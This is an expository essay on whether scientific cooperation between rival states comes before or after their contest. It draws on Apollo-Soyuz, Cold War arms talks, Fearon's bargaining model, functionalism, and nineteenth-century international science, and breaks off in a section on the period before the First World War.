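# Whether International Scientific Cooperation Follows or Precedes Rivalry

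## What it means for cooperation to come before or after rivalry

International scientific cooperation is work across borders on a shared scientific task, from exchanging results to running a joint facility or mission. Rivalry between states is a lasting contest in which each treats the other's gains as a threat to its security or standing. American and Soviet researchers worked together on vaccines, fusion energy, spaceflight and the detection of nuclear tests while their governments prepared for war with each other. People who study such episodes disagree about the order of events. Some hold that serious cooperation begins only after the contest has established how the rivals rank and on what terms they will deal with each other. Others hold that shared science comes first and helps the rivals reach terms, or that it goes on alongside the contest. The question has come up again over artificial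 intelligence, a field in which the United States and China now compete.

One case fits both accounts. On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked in orbit with a Soviet Soyuz, and the two commanders shook hands. The craft stayed joined for about 47 hours, as Herridge (2020) recounts in *The Apollo-Soyuz Test Project*. If the story starts with the American Moon landing six years earlier, the docking is cooperation after a contest that one side had won, which left the two able to work together. But the Cold War lasted another sixteen years. *Working with the “Enemy”*, a case study of how the two teams collaborated, places the project "at the height of the Cold War", which makes it cooperation during rivalry. "Height" is too strong, since 1975 fell in one of the calmer stretches of the period, but each country still had thousands of nuclear warheads ready for use against the other.

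### The race and the rivalry

The two descriptions clash because they refer to different contests. One is a race in a single field, in this case to put people on the Moon. The other is the wider rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included Berlin, Korea, nuclear missiles and the allegiance of newly independent countries. The rivalry continued after the race ended in July 1969. A rivalry can also soften while a race in one field continues. In the 1970s the two states signed treaties limiting their nuclear forces, but both kept fitting more warheads to their missiles.

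The people in a race also do not always know that it is over. In October 1969, Western observers still expected a Soviet answer to the Moon landing because the Soviet government kept its plans secret. Soviet officials denied that they had ever been racing.

The rivalry has firmer dates. The Cold War is usually dated from 1947, when President Harry Truman promised American support to governments resisting communism, to 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved. Relations varied considerably during that period.

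| Years | Relations | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1953 | Tense | Berlin blockade (1948–49); first Soviet atomic test and founding of NATO (1949); Korean War (1950–53) |
| 1953–1957 | Partial thaw | Death of Stalin (1953); Geneva summit (1955); Soviet suppression of the Hungarian rising (1956) |
| 1957–1962 | Tense | Sputnik, the first artificial satellite (1957); Berlin Wall (1961); Cuban missile crisis (1962) |
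| 1963–1968 | Mixed | Partial ban on nuclear tests (1963); American escalation in Vietnam; invasion of Czechoslovakia (1968) |
| Late 1960s–1979 | Détente, the easing of American–Soviet tension | First treaties limiting nuclear arms (1972); Apollo–Soyuz docking (1975) |
| 1979–1985 | Tense | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan (1979); new missiles in Europe |
| 1985–1991 | Easing, then the end | Mikhail Gorbachev in power (1985); revolutions in eastern Europe (1989); Soviet dissolution (1991) |

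The labels are rough, and scientific cooperation did not follow them closely. In the autumn of 1956, while Soviet tanks crushed the uprising in Budapest, Soviet and American scientists were both preparing for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme to observe the Earth and near space in 1957 and 1958.

### Four possible patterns

Cooperation may follow rivalry, with the sides competing until the outcome is clear and only then working together. On this reading, the Moon landing opened the way for the US-Soviet talks of 1970 and the joint flight of 1975.

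Cooperation may also precede rivalry, which can mean two things, one a much stronger claim than the other. The stronger claim, which is the one people argue about, is that scientific contact begins before rivals have settled their terms and helps them do so. If that is right, the exchanges between American and Soviet space scientists in the late 1950s and early 1960s began the process that led to the Apollo–Soyuz docking, and perhaps to some of détente as well. The weaker claim is only that countries sometimes collaborate for years and then become rivals, which can be true even if science had no effect on the politics.

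Cooperation and rivalry may occur at the same time. In *International Cooperation during the Space Race* (2022), the political scientist Mai'a Davis Cross argues that leaders on both sides sincerely sought to work together in space throughout the period from 1957 to 1969, while also trying to win the race. According to Cross, American space historians and the public have remembered the race and overlooked these efforts to cooperate.

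Cooperation and rivalry may also alternate. Herridge notes that after the 1975 flight, American astronauts and Russian cosmonauts did not fly together again until 1994, and their spacecraft did not dock again until June 1995. The 1975 flight therefore looks more like a temporary turn toward cooperation than the start of a lasting one.

### How deep the cooperation goes

Which pattern fits depends heavily on what counts as cooperation. Swapping weather data and letting foreign inspectors into a weapons site are both cooperation, and a government that is happy to do the one may never consider the other. Four depths cover most of the range:

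1. Exchange of results and visits. Each side tells the other what it has found, and scientists go to each other's conferences and laboratories. Either government can stop this tomorrow at little cost.
2. Joint research. Teams from both countries plan and carry out work together, so each sees how the other works as well as what it has found.
3. Shared facilities or missions. Both put money and hardware into one undertaking that neither can finish alone. In 1975 each crew's safety depended partly on the other country's engineering.
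4. Agreements that limit or verify what each side does. A state accepts restrictions on what it may build or test, or lets its rival check.

The list is ordered roughly by how much a state entrusts to the other. States need not take the steps in order, though, as American–Soviet dealings in space show. The International Geophysical Year, which included the exchange of results, was already under way when Sputnik was launched, so cooperation at that level existed from the start of the race. The two governments made modest agreements on satellite work in 1962, in the middle of the race. In 1967, while the Moon race was still undecided, both signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Only the shared mission came after 1969.

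Cooperation between the two countries therefore ran alongside the race if measured by data exchange, but followed it if measured by joint flights. The treaty complicates the claim that deeper cooperation comes later, because it came eight years before the docking. It may have been easy to agree on because neither government much wanted to station bombs in orbit. If so, the depth of an agreement depends on what it makes a state give up, and its legal form is a poor guide to that depth.

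### The view that the two are interlocked

Some historians of science would object to the question itself, since neither competition nor cooperation can come first if the two are always present together. The sociologist Robert K. Merton was already writing in 1942 of "competitive cooperation" among scientists, who race one another for priority while treating knowledge as common property. Kärin Nickelsen, a historian in Munich, took up the theme with Fabian Krämer in 2016 and later led a research group on it. *Wechselwirkung* (2022), an essay Nickelsen wrote in German, presents the group's position that competition and cooperation in science do not exclude each other and that each shapes the other.

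Nickelsen's account of the 1975 docking is a good example. The United States was running out of money for space, and the Soviet Union wanted to hide that it had fallen behind, so both had reason to pause the race. Both also hoped to impress a world public that now liked to see the superpowers getting along, so cooperation had become one way of competing. Nickelsen compares the arrangement to a cartel, in which competitors agree to stop competing on one front because it suits them all. Even so, *The Thorny Road to a Handshake* (Volf, 2025) describes structural barriers and differences in operating methods that hindered trust between the two programmes.

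In the human genome project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, a race grew out of cooperation and depended on it. As Nickelsen tells it, competing laboratories agreed to work jointly because the task was enormous, money was short and the methods were slow. They also agreed to put their raw data into a common database every 24 hours. Each laboratory gave up a short-term advantage, but the rule protected all of them from someone later locking the data away. Then Craig Venter left the network and started a rival commercial effort. A bitter race followed, which ended in a draw after Bill Clinton and Tony Blair stepped in. Venter's speed later turned out to have owed a great deal to the public database.

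Pressure from outside can have a similar effect. In the 1970s and 1980s, Western European governments saw their countries falling behind Japan and North America, and responded by promoting joint research among them, although they also competed with one another. Kosmützky and Krücken (2025), in *Competition and cooperation in universities and science*, claim more generally that growing competition among scientists, universities and states produces more cooperation and new forms of it.

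*Kooperation und Konkurrenz in Wissenschaft und Forschungspolitik (ca. 1970–2000)* (Brandt, Nickelsen and colleagues, 2025), the Munich group's collected volume, extends the argument to cases from Europe and the United States, including dealings between East and West German scholars. It finds the relationships "often unstable but always interrelated". The group's description of its work, LMU Munich's *Our Project*, goes further and holds that only those who belong to cooperative structures can hope to succeed in competition.

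It is unclear how far this applies to rival states, since much of the evidence concerns scientists, universities and funding bodies. A state that misjudges a rival may lose much more than the credit or money a laboratory loses when it is beaten in a race, which gives governments reasons for secrecy that a university department seldom has. The thesis also leaves open a modified version of the question of order. If the relationship changes over time and from field to field, as the group says, one can still ask whether the end of a contest is one of the things that changes it.

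### Why the dates alone settle little

Cooperation is hard to date because it begins in stages. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, sent NASA an encouraging letter in December 1969. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved talks in May 1970. The two governments signed the agreement for the joint flight in May 1972, and the flight took place in July 1975. If we date the cooperation from the letter or the approval of talks, it came well before the arms treaties of May 1972 and may have helped détente along, but if we date it from the agreement, it looks like a by-product of the summit where the leaders also signed those treaties. However, the arms talks had already opened in November 1969, a month before Keldysh wrote.

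A chronology also depends on which events it includes. In March 1970 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, told the *New York Times* that the agency had tried 27 times in a decade to start discussions with the Soviets on cooperation. A list of completed joint missions omits those attempts, which makes cooperation look easier than it was and hides the best evidence of what stood in the way. Counting every proposal as cooperation, however, overstates how much took place. Cross, who wants the forgotten efforts remembered, concedes that the effort to cooperate was often stronger than the cooperation that resulted.

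The hardest problem is that an event can follow another without having needed it. In domestic policy, for example, Congress passed a large programme of support for science education in 1958, the year after Sputnik's launch, and the usual story is that the shock produced the law. But CSIS's *Tech-Politik*, a summary of discussions with five historians, reports that officials had most of the ideas ready and that draft bills already existed. Sputnik created the political opportunity to pass the law, so it probably explains the law's timing much better than its content.

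The same doubt applies to 1975. The Moon landing gave the United States a recognised lead, but other things had changed too. NASA's budget had been shrinking since 1967, Soviet leaders had grown less generous to their own programme, the public was losing interest in space spectaculars, and détente was beginning. Any of these might have brought the two sides together even without a winner on the Moon, and a single case cannot separate their effects.

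### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that cooperation follows rivalry would be an offer that one side refused while the contest was open and accepted on much the same terms once the result was clear. Records in which the decision-makers gave the result as their reason would also help. A few papers exchanged during the contest would not count against the claim, but a deep joint project that began while the contest was wide open would.

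The claim that cooperation comes first requires a traceable link between scientific contact and the terms later negotiated. For example, the same scientists might have taken part in the negotiations, or diplomats might have adopted a method of measurement that scientists had developed together. Showing that contact came earlier is not enough, because American and Soviet scientists had some contact through most of the Cold War.

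If cooperation and rivalry occur together, cooperation at a given depth should stay fairly steady through tense and relaxed years and not collapse at every crisis. Documents showing that governments cooperated in order to compete would also be consistent with this view.

Alternation is the hardest pattern to establish, because a single change from rivalry to cooperation looks the same as cooperation following rivalry. Telling them apart takes at least two full cycles. The joint American and Russian spaceflights of 1975 and 1994, with none in the nineteen years between, could be two such cycles. But by 1994 the Soviet Union no longer existed and the Cold War was over, so the return to cooperation fits the claim that cooperation follows rivalry equally well.

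## Why a contest may have to settle rank and terms first

Two states may both want to work together but disagree about how. Each may then wait in the hope that the other will give way, and they remain rivals while they wait. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models this idea mathematically and provides a precise argument for expecting a contest to come before cooperation.

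Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and others had argued that states can cooperate without a world government, provided that they expect to keep dealing with each other and can punish a partner who breaks the rules. Their work, known as cooperation theory, concentrated on cheating. James Fearon, a political scientist, objected that it left out an earlier step. States can nearly always write an agreement in more than one way, and they have to choose one before anybody can cheat on it.

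### Two deals and two phases

Suppose two states could run a laboratory together. Both would rather have the laboratory than not, but each wants it on its own soil and under its own rules. In Fearon's model, likewise, state 1 prefers deal x, state 2 prefers deal y, and both prefer either deal to none.

In the bargaining phase, each state holds out for the deal it prefers. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, in which waiting hurts both sides and whoever gives up first concedes the better deal to the other. In the enforcement phase, the states carry out the deal they agreed on, and each has to worry that the other will cheat.

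The terms of a deal are a number between 0 and 1. From a deal z, state 1 gets a benefit of z per year and state 2 gets 1 − z, so better terms for one are worse terms for the other. (Fearon leaves the unit of time open until the numerical example, which uses years.) The other symbols are these:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | The two possible deals; x is the larger number, so it suits state 1 |
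| z | Whichever of the two deals the states adopt |
| a | Yearly gain from cheating while the other side cooperates (more than 1) |
| b | Yearly loss from cooperating while the other side cheats |
| c1, c2 | Yearly loss to state 1 and state 2 when there is no cooperation (each less than b) |
| Δ | Detection lag, the time a state needs to notice cheating and respond |
| r | Discount rate, or how quickly a payoff loses value as it recedes into the future |

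A small r means that the states care a lot about later years, which political scientists call a long shadow of the future.

The enforcement phase is a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept quiet. In Fearon's version the yearly payoffs, with state 1's given first, are:

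| | State 2 cooperates | State 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 cooperates** | z, 1 − z | −b, a |
| **State 1 cheats** | a, −b | −c1, −c2 |

If state 2 cooperates, state 1 gets a payoff of a by cheating and at most 1 by cooperating. If state 2 cheats, state 1 loses c1 by cheating too and the larger amount b by cooperating. State 1 therefore does better by cheating in either case, and in a single round both states would cheat and miss the benefits of the deal. Repetition can change this because a state that cheats now can expect punishment later. Fearon assumes that both sides stop cooperating for good once either catches the other cheating. He uses this severe punishment only for convenience, and the main results do not depend on it.

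### When a deal will hold

A state that cheats collects a until the other side notices, and after that loses c1 or c2 every year. The deal holds if neither state comes out ahead by doing this. Fearon shows that this is so when

rΔ ≤ min{ ln[(a + c1)/(a − z)], ln[(a + c2)/(a − (1 − z))] }

where ln is the natural logarithm and min means the smaller of the two values. The smaller value belongs to the state with more reason to cheat, so that state decides whether the deal survives. Quick detection helps, and so does a long shadow of the future. A small reward for cheating and a high cost of living without cooperation also make the condition easier to meet.

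The terms of a deal affect how quickly the states must be able to detect cheating for it to hold. With invented values of 2 for a, 1 for both costs and 0.1 for r, an even split (z = 0.5) holds if they can detect cheating within about 6.9 years, while a deal that gives state 1 everything (z = 1) holds only if they can detect it within about 4.1 years. The exact years depend on the values chosen, but between states with equal costs a lopsided deal is always more fragile than an even one, because the state with the poor share has less to lose by breaking it. A state that suffers badly without cooperation will put up with worse terms, so Fearon treats the state with the lower cost of going without a deal as the more powerful one on that issue.

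If neither x nor y meets the condition, the states have no reason to bargain seriously. A state could hold out forever, or concede tomorrow and ignore what it signed. Fearon expects such states to discuss how they might monitor a deal, sign something vague, or not talk at all.

Serious negotiations happen mostly where governments already think they can manage cheating, so anyone who studies only negotiations will underestimate the problem. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued similarly that governments make treaties only as deep as they expect to be able to enforce.

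### Why patience can delay agreement

When both deals would hold, there is something to fight over. The winner of the bargaining phase gets the better deal in every later year, and that advantage is worth (x − y)/r today. Fearon finds that, if nobody concedes at the start, the average time until agreement is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

In Fearon's numerical example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 0.1. The square bracket equals 10, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives 1, so the average delay is one year. Because the chance that one side gives way is the same at every moment, the chance of agreement within that year is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

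The formula comes from comparing what each state gains and loses by waiting. For state 1, winning is worth 1/0.1 = 10, and it loses 5 for each year it waits instead of accepting y. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if state 2 concedes at a rate of at least 0.5 per year, since 0.5 × 10 = 5. State 2 makes the same calculation about state 1. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its plan, each concedes at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. The two rates add up to 1 per year, so the average wait is one year.

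| Case | Value of winning | Yearly cost of waiting | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon's example | 10 | 5 | 1 year | 63% |
| r halved to 0.05 | 20 | 5 | 2 years | 39% |
| Both costs lowered to 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 years | 18% |

Halving r doubles the value of winning but doesn't change the yearly cost of waiting. Each state is then willing to wait even if the other is only half as likely to give way, so the delay doubles. Lowering the costs from 5 to 1 lengthens the delay even more. A standoff that does little harm can last a long time, so rivals who are comfortable without a deal are the least likely to reach one soon.

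Cooperation theorists had treated a long shadow of the future as good for cooperation because it makes the threat of punishment more effective. That remains true in Fearon's model, but the longest detection lag at which a deal still holds and the average delay before a deal are both proportional to 1/r, where r is the rate at which states discount the future. When r halves, states can tolerate cheating that takes twice as long to detect, but they also take twice as long to agree. By contrast, when states lose more by going without cooperation, deals are both quicker to reach and easier to enforce.

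How long a deal lasts matters in the same way. If its benefits will end soon, each side gains less by holding out for better terms. Fearon's example is central banks agreeing to support a currency. By the same logic, rivals should find it easier to agree on a single expedition or joint mission than on a permanent institution.

A long standoff is not inevitable. The 63% comes from the game's slowest equilibrium, and in others one side may concede immediately. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that only two deals are possible. In standard bargaining models, the states would agree at once if they could offer any compromise and each knew exactly what the other would accept. Fearon defends the assumption by arguing that governments often find it hard to build support at home for a new offer, and he predicts costly standoffs only in some cases.

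### How waiting can reveal rank

Rank has hardly mattered so far, because the average delay depends on the sum of c1 and c2. For a given sum, the delay is the same whether the two states suffer equally or very unequally. Rank becomes important when the states do not know each other's costs.

Fearon has a separate version of the model for this. Each state's cost lies somewhere between 1 and 2, each knows only its own, and the deals are again 1 and 0. A state with cost c then holds out until time

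t(c) = (1/r) ln[c / (2(c − 1))]

With r at 0.1, a state whose cost is 2 gives in immediately. One whose cost is 1.5 waits about four years, and one whose cost is 1.1 waits about seventeen. The state that can more easily do without a deal outlasts the other and gets its preferred terms. It cannot prove that its costs are low by announcing it, because a state with high costs would say the same. It has to bear those costs until the other side is convinced.

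This is the clearest sense in which a contest can settle rank before cooperation starts. But it is narrower than the everyday meaning of rank, because a country with better rockets or more warheads may still need the deal more than its rival does.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell, another political scientist, gives a reason to doubt that uncertainty can explain very long conflicts. Enemies learn about each other as they fight, and after a few years there may be little left to discover. Powell was writing about wars, but the objection seems just as strong for an arms race lasting decades. It doesn't apply to Fearon's simpler version, in which the states know everything and may still hold out. In that version, however, waiting reveals nothing about who is stronger.

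### Outlasting the Soviet economy

Fearon's main historical evidence comes from American arms policy in the 1950s. The Soviet government refused to let inspectors in, and Nikita Khrushchev compared the American promise not to spy to the promise of a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese. In Fearon's model, two sides do not bargain seriously if neither can monitor a deal, and the arms talks of the 1950s were largely for show. Serious bargaining began in the early 1960s over a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which each side could check from outside the other's territory. Satellites later made it possible to check limits on missiles in the same way.

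Fearon thinks poor monitoring is only part of the explanation. In a June 1955 memorandum on disarmament, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that "the Soviet Bloc economy cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output." He concluded that America's greater military potential gave it bargaining power, which it should not give up for little in return. This is very close to the reasoning of a state in a war of attrition. The arms race was expensive, but Dulles expected the Soviet side to have to back down first and thought the terms available then would be worth the wait.

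The memorandum was probably the one that Dulles drafted on 29 June, the day before a National Security Council meeting, and that the State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy* lists as personal and private. If so, it is better evidence than a speech, because Dulles had no outside audience to impress. The public proposals of that summer are harder to take at face value. At the Geneva summit in July, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country could photograph the other from the air. Dulles supported the idea as a way to relieve pressure from the public and allies while the United States continued a race in which it was doing well.

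Matthew Evangelista, who studied the same negotiations in 1990, argues instead that most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. If he is right, there was no bargaining problem to solve, because there was no deal that both sides preferred to having none.

Some of the documents support Evangelista. In a June memorandum to the secretary of defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) repeated their view that it was "most unrealistic" to expect a disarmament agreement with the Soviet Union to do anything but seriously harm American security. But they based this partly on past Soviet conduct, which sounds more like an expectation of cheating than a preference for racing. The State Department has published a record of a private dinner at which Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant on disarmament, said his group had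 decided that substantial disarmament was not in the American interest. The official who wrote the record replied that the country could not go on much longer pretending otherwise. But Stassen did want to stabilise forces at about their existing level, which would also have required some kind of understanding. He opposed going lower because, he said, the Soviet Union could reverse course more quickly.

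Evangelista and Fearon disagree less than it first appears. Evangelista accepts that Eisenhower and Dulles found the arms race costly, but attributes the real resistance to the Joint Chiefs, who had institutional reasons to want more weapons and, in Evangelista's view, could block a deal. Fearon answers that the chiefs had no formal veto, although their testimony to Congress could sometimes amount to one. Fearon concedes that if the chiefs could have blocked any agreement, Dulles's strategy was sufficient to produce the policy but not necessary.

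The memorandum shows convincingly how one powerful official reasoned. It is weaker evidence that this reasoning kept the two countries apart, especially since Fearon says little about what Soviet leaders would have accepted. Terms eventually moved toward the American position. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles, as Ronald Reagan had proposed in 1981, and to admit inspectors. But that was thirty-two years after Dulles wrote, and Mikhail Gorbachev's new outlook may explain the change just as well as economic exhaustion does.

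Evidence from other fields supports this mechanism but does not prove it. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, shortly before the American negotiators' legal authority ran out. Russia and Japan have argued for decades over the Kuril Islands, where a settlement would be expected to last indefinitely. Fearon admits that nobody can measure governments' discount rates well, so such comparisons are rough.

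### Fear of the other side's gains

In Fearon's model, a state turns down a good deal because it hopes for a better one. In 1988 Joseph Grieco, a political scientist of the realist school, proposed a different reason, known as the relative-gains argument. A state may refuse a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits its rival more, and the rival may later turn the difference into power.

The bargaining and relative-gains explanations are easy to confuse, since in both cases negotiators argue about who gets how much. Better terms would satisfy the reluctant state in a bargaining problem, but in a relative-gains problem at least one state would reject every possible division of the benefits because it fears what the other will do with its share.

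Duncan Snidal asked why states could not simply adjust the division of benefits until neither gained on the other. Grieco answered that real states sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to expect them to routinely bargain the problem away. Fearon sides with Snidal and argues that relative gains can block cooperation only if states can neither promise not to exploit a future advantage nor divide the benefits without changing their bargaining power. If they cannot agree on such a division because each wants more, the underlying problem is again bargaining.

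Fearon also finds the evidence weak. Grieco studied trade negotiations between the United States and the European Community. Both sides bargained hard, but there is little sign that either feared the other would use its gains for military threats or economic extortion. A government that wants its own high-technology firms to prosper is seeking an absolute gain, even if that gain comes at a competitor's expense.

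Snidal also argued that the concern weakens as the number of states grows, because a state that refuses to deal with one partner may fall behind all the others. The contest between the United States and the Soviet Union was close to the two-state case, in which the concern is strongest.

Scientific results may also fit Fearon's second condition better than trade does. Two countries cannot split a discovery 60–40 or take it back after sharing it, and the same finding is worth more to the country with the industry to use it. This should matter most in research with both civilian and military uses. A state can still compensate its partner with money, equipment or access to something else, so the problem can sometimes be solved.

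### When power shifts quickly

A settled ranking helps little if both sides expect it to change. Suppose one state is weak now but growing fast. To persuade the stronger state not to attack, the weaker one must promise it a share of whatever they are dividing, both now and in later years. But once the weaker state has grown, it will be able to keep the later share for itself. Both sides can foresee this, so the stronger state has little reason to trust the promise and may attack while it still has the advantage.

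Powell shows that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would together lose by fighting. In the simplest case, a war destroys a fraction d of the value in dispute, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by an amount s. If both states care a great deal about the future, the declining state prefers to fight when s(1 − d) > d. If a war would destroy a fifth of the value, the threshold is 25 percentage points, so the states can still reach a deal if the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 40% to 60%, but not if it is about to go from 40% to 70%.

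Powell's argument applies whatever causes the shift, whether economic growth or a concession that makes the other side stronger. If the cause is a concession, it overlaps with the relative-gains argument, because the agreement itself changes what each side will be able to demand.

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested the theory with 72 students who played for money. In each pair, player A proposed a division of a resource, and player B could accept it or force a costly lottery for the whole. A's chance of winning the lottery rose from 30% in the first round to 70% afterwards. The game had a 30% chance of continuing after each round in some sessions and a 70% chance in others. In theory, B should accept a suitable first offer when the game is likely to end soon, but reject any first offer when it is likely to continue, because no first offer could then make up for A's later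 advantage.

Once the students had some experience, they rejected 51% of first offers in the short game and 63% in the long game. The difference is in the predicted direction but might be due to chance (p = 0.08). It was clearer among offers of at least half the resource, with 45% rejected in the short game and 61% in the long game. Both differences are much smaller than the theory predicts, since it expects no rejections in the short game and only rejections in the long game. Students may have rejected more offers than predicted in the short game partly because A's offers were, on average, less generous than the theory requires. The experiment modestly supports Powell's mechanism. It did not test Fearon's war of attrition, which delays agreement even when power is not shifting.

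Powell's argument is about war, but a similar worry can arise over research. A country that leads in a technology and expects a rival to overtake it has reason to keep its results to itself, because the rival cannot easily commit to keep sharing once it is ahead.

### Equality or a clear lead

People who think a contest has to settle rank first disagree about which ranking allows cooperation. Some think rivals cooperate once they reach parity, meaning that they are equal, or see themselves as equal, in the capability that matters. Others think rivals cooperate once one side has a lead that both recognise.

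The argument for parity is that neither side expects to win by continuing, and each can answer cheating in kind. Fearon's enforcement condition partly supports this, since an even deal is the most robust one between states with equal costs. The usual historical example is détente, because the 1972 arms treaties came after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles.

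Parity can also be dangerous. When one state is catching up, power is still shifting at the point where the two are equal, which is the situation Powell worries about. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that major wars are most likely when a challenger draws level with the dominant state. Parity should therefore help most when both sides expect it to last.

A lead may bring agreement sooner because both states know which of them could hold out longer, so they have less to learn by waiting. A leading state that can easily do without a deal may also be unwilling to keep any agreement that doesn't favour it. The weaker state then gains nothing by holding out for better terms, and in Fearon's model it concedes at once.

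But the leading side may want the deal less, or may expect better terms later. In 1955, Dulles believed that the United States was ahead and concluded that it should wait. An advantage alone did not produce cooperation, because the Soviet government had not accepted his ranking of the two sides. The lead claim depends on whether the trailing side thinks it can still change the result.

The years around 1970 can be cited for both the claim that cooperation follows a clear lead and the claim that it follows parity. The United States was clearly ahead in sending people to the Moon, but it was close to parity with the Soviet Union in missiles. Either claim can be tested only if it specifies in advance which capability matters for which kind of cooperation.

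Hegemonic stability theory is a broader version of the lead claim. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Depression of the 1930s was so severe partly because no country led the world economy. Britain could no longer keep markets open and lend in a crisis, and the United States was not yet willing to. Later scholars generalised this, arguing that a dominant state gains so much from a stable order that it will maintain that order on its own, and that it can reward or punish other states to keep them in line.

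The theory fits rivals less well than it fits allies. After 1945 the United States led an economic order that the Soviet Union largely did not belong to. American dominance may have helped Western European countries cooperate with each other, but it did not bring the main rival into that order.

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane replied to the theory by arguing that institutions can outlast the state that sponsored them. They are hard to create, but once they exist they show members who is keeping the rules, make a good reputation valuable and let members trade concessions across issues. Fearon adds that institutions can make bargaining easier, because they supply precedents and make a breakdown more politically damaging. However, the longer states expect an institution to last, the more they have at stake when they design it. A leading state may therefore be more useful at the founding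 than afterwards.

### Which work is shared, with whom, and who owns it

Rivals negotiating a scientific deal mostly have to decide which topics are open and which stay secret, who may take part, and who owns the results. Terms that suit one side can harm the other. A country that leads in a field often wants to share less of it than the country behind would like, so the two may agree that cooperation is desirable and still spend years arguing over its scope.

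Governments can draw the line between open and secret work by purpose. The 1953 convention that established CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, excludes work for military requirements and provides for the publication of results. Governments can also draw the line by topic, choosing one where cheating would bring little advantage and be easy to detect. In Fearon's terms, the first condition lowers a and the second shortens Δ. A narrow agreement may hold where a broad one would collapse, but it delivers less.

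States can disagree as sharply about who may join a project as about its terms. The People's Republic of China withdrew from the International Geophysical Year in 1957 because the organisers had admitted scientists from Taiwan. In a negotiation with several parties, the others can threaten to go ahead without a state that holds out. France and Germany did this to Britain during the negotiations for the Single European Act of 1986 by raising the possibility of a free trade area between themselves. Fearon notes that the risk of exclusion works like a higher discount rate, since a state that waits may end up with nothing. The threat is not credible against a state that the project needs, and in a contest between two powers there may be no other partner available.

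Ownership rules determine who benefits after the work is finished. Under the 1998 agreement on the International Space Station, the law generally treats an invention made in one of the station's modules as if it had been made in the territory of the partner that registered the module, so the partners could share the station without merging their patent systems.

Once negotiators have found a boundary that works, it tends to become the starting point for the next agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a solution a focal point, meaning one that people settle on because each expects the others to. Precedents can shorten later contests over terms, but the boundary they preserve may reflect an old balance of power.

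### The argument for starting with technical work

Functionalists reverse this order and put cooperation first. The political theorist David Mitrany set out the idea in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He doubted that states would give up sovereignty by signing a world constitution, but thought they might hand over particular tasks that no country could perform well alone, such as running railways and shipping or controlling disease. Each task would have its own organisation, with whatever members and powers it needed.

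Peace was supposed to follow gradually. Officials and experts would get used to solving problems together, and their successes would create demand for cooperation on related problems. As people came to depend on the services this cooperation provided, a quarrel that interrupted them would do more harm. Governments would not have to settle their political differences first, because those would matter less over time. Ernst Haas and other scholars later revised the theory to explain European integration, giving more weight to interest groups and to political leaders who choose to extend cooperation from one field to the next.

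Fearon's model leaves room for science to come before a negotiation and help make it possible. New scientific knowledge can show governments a benefit they had not seen, as happened with the treaty to protect the ozone layer. A new instrument can make it possible to monitor an agreement that was previously unenforceable. But neither settles whether the states choose x or y. A better instrument may even start a standoff, since states have no reason to fight over terms until they expect the agreement to hold.

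The main objection to functionalism is that governments decide which tasks count as technical. They allow experts to cooperate where the political stakes are low and take back control when the stakes rise. If so, technical cooperation reflects the state of political relations and does little to change them. The international telegraph and postal unions, founded in 1865 and 1874, were both working well when their leading members went to war with one another in 1914.

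Functionalists have a better example in the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952 and put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority. France and Germany had fought three major wars in the previous hundred years, and they have not fought since. But Germany had lost the last of those wars, West Germany was still under partial occupation, and the United States was protecting both countries against the Soviet Union. War had largely settled their relative rank before the technical work began.

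## International science before and after the First World War

The First World War also ended with one side clearly ahead, but cooperation did not follow. Scientists in the victorious countries kept their German colleagues out of the main international bodies until 1926, and when they invited Germany to join, the German academies declined. Before the war, scientists in these same countries had cooperated internationally more than ever, while their governments formed hostile alliances and armed against each other.

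### Shared measurements and national prizes

Some sciences need observations from many countries, because nobody can map the whole sky or follow the weather from a single place. For a long time, though, scientists could not keep such projects going. In *Who Gets to Set the Research Agenda for the Planet?*, Coen (2023) recounts an early failure from the historian Lorraine Daston's book *Rivals*. An eighteenth-century German learned society asked 27 foreign academies to join a worldwide weather network but found only eight loyal correspondents, and the network collapsed in 1795 when the French army invaded. Daston thinks later efforts did better partly because railways and steamships let scientists meet regularly. People who had shared banquets and sightseeing trips found it easier to compromise over rules.

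International scientific projects multiplied from the 1860s. According to MacLeod's history of the Allied academies, *Der wissenschaftliche Internationalismus in der Krise*, thirteen countries took part in an 1862 meeting on geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape. In 1875 governments signed a convention on the metre and set up a bureau outside Paris to maintain common standards. *The dream that never dies* (Fox, 2017) describes the Carte du Ciel, a map of millions of stars that astronomers began in 1887. Twenty-two observatories agreed to follow the same procedures and exchange their readings. They expected the map to take twenty years, but it was still unfinished when newer technology overtook it in the 1970s.

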